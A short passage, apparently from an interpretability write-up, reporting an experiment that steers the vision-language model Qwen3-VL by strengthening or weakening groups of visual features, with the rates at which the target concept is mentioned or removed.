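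The steering experiment used Qwen3-VL. Strengthening all the features in a group made the model mention the target concept in 71% of cases, compared with 60% for the best single feature and 11% without steering. Weakening the group removed the concept in 40% of cases. Groups of visual features can evidently control what the model reports, but the experiment doesn't test whether the language model represents those concepts the same way it does in text.
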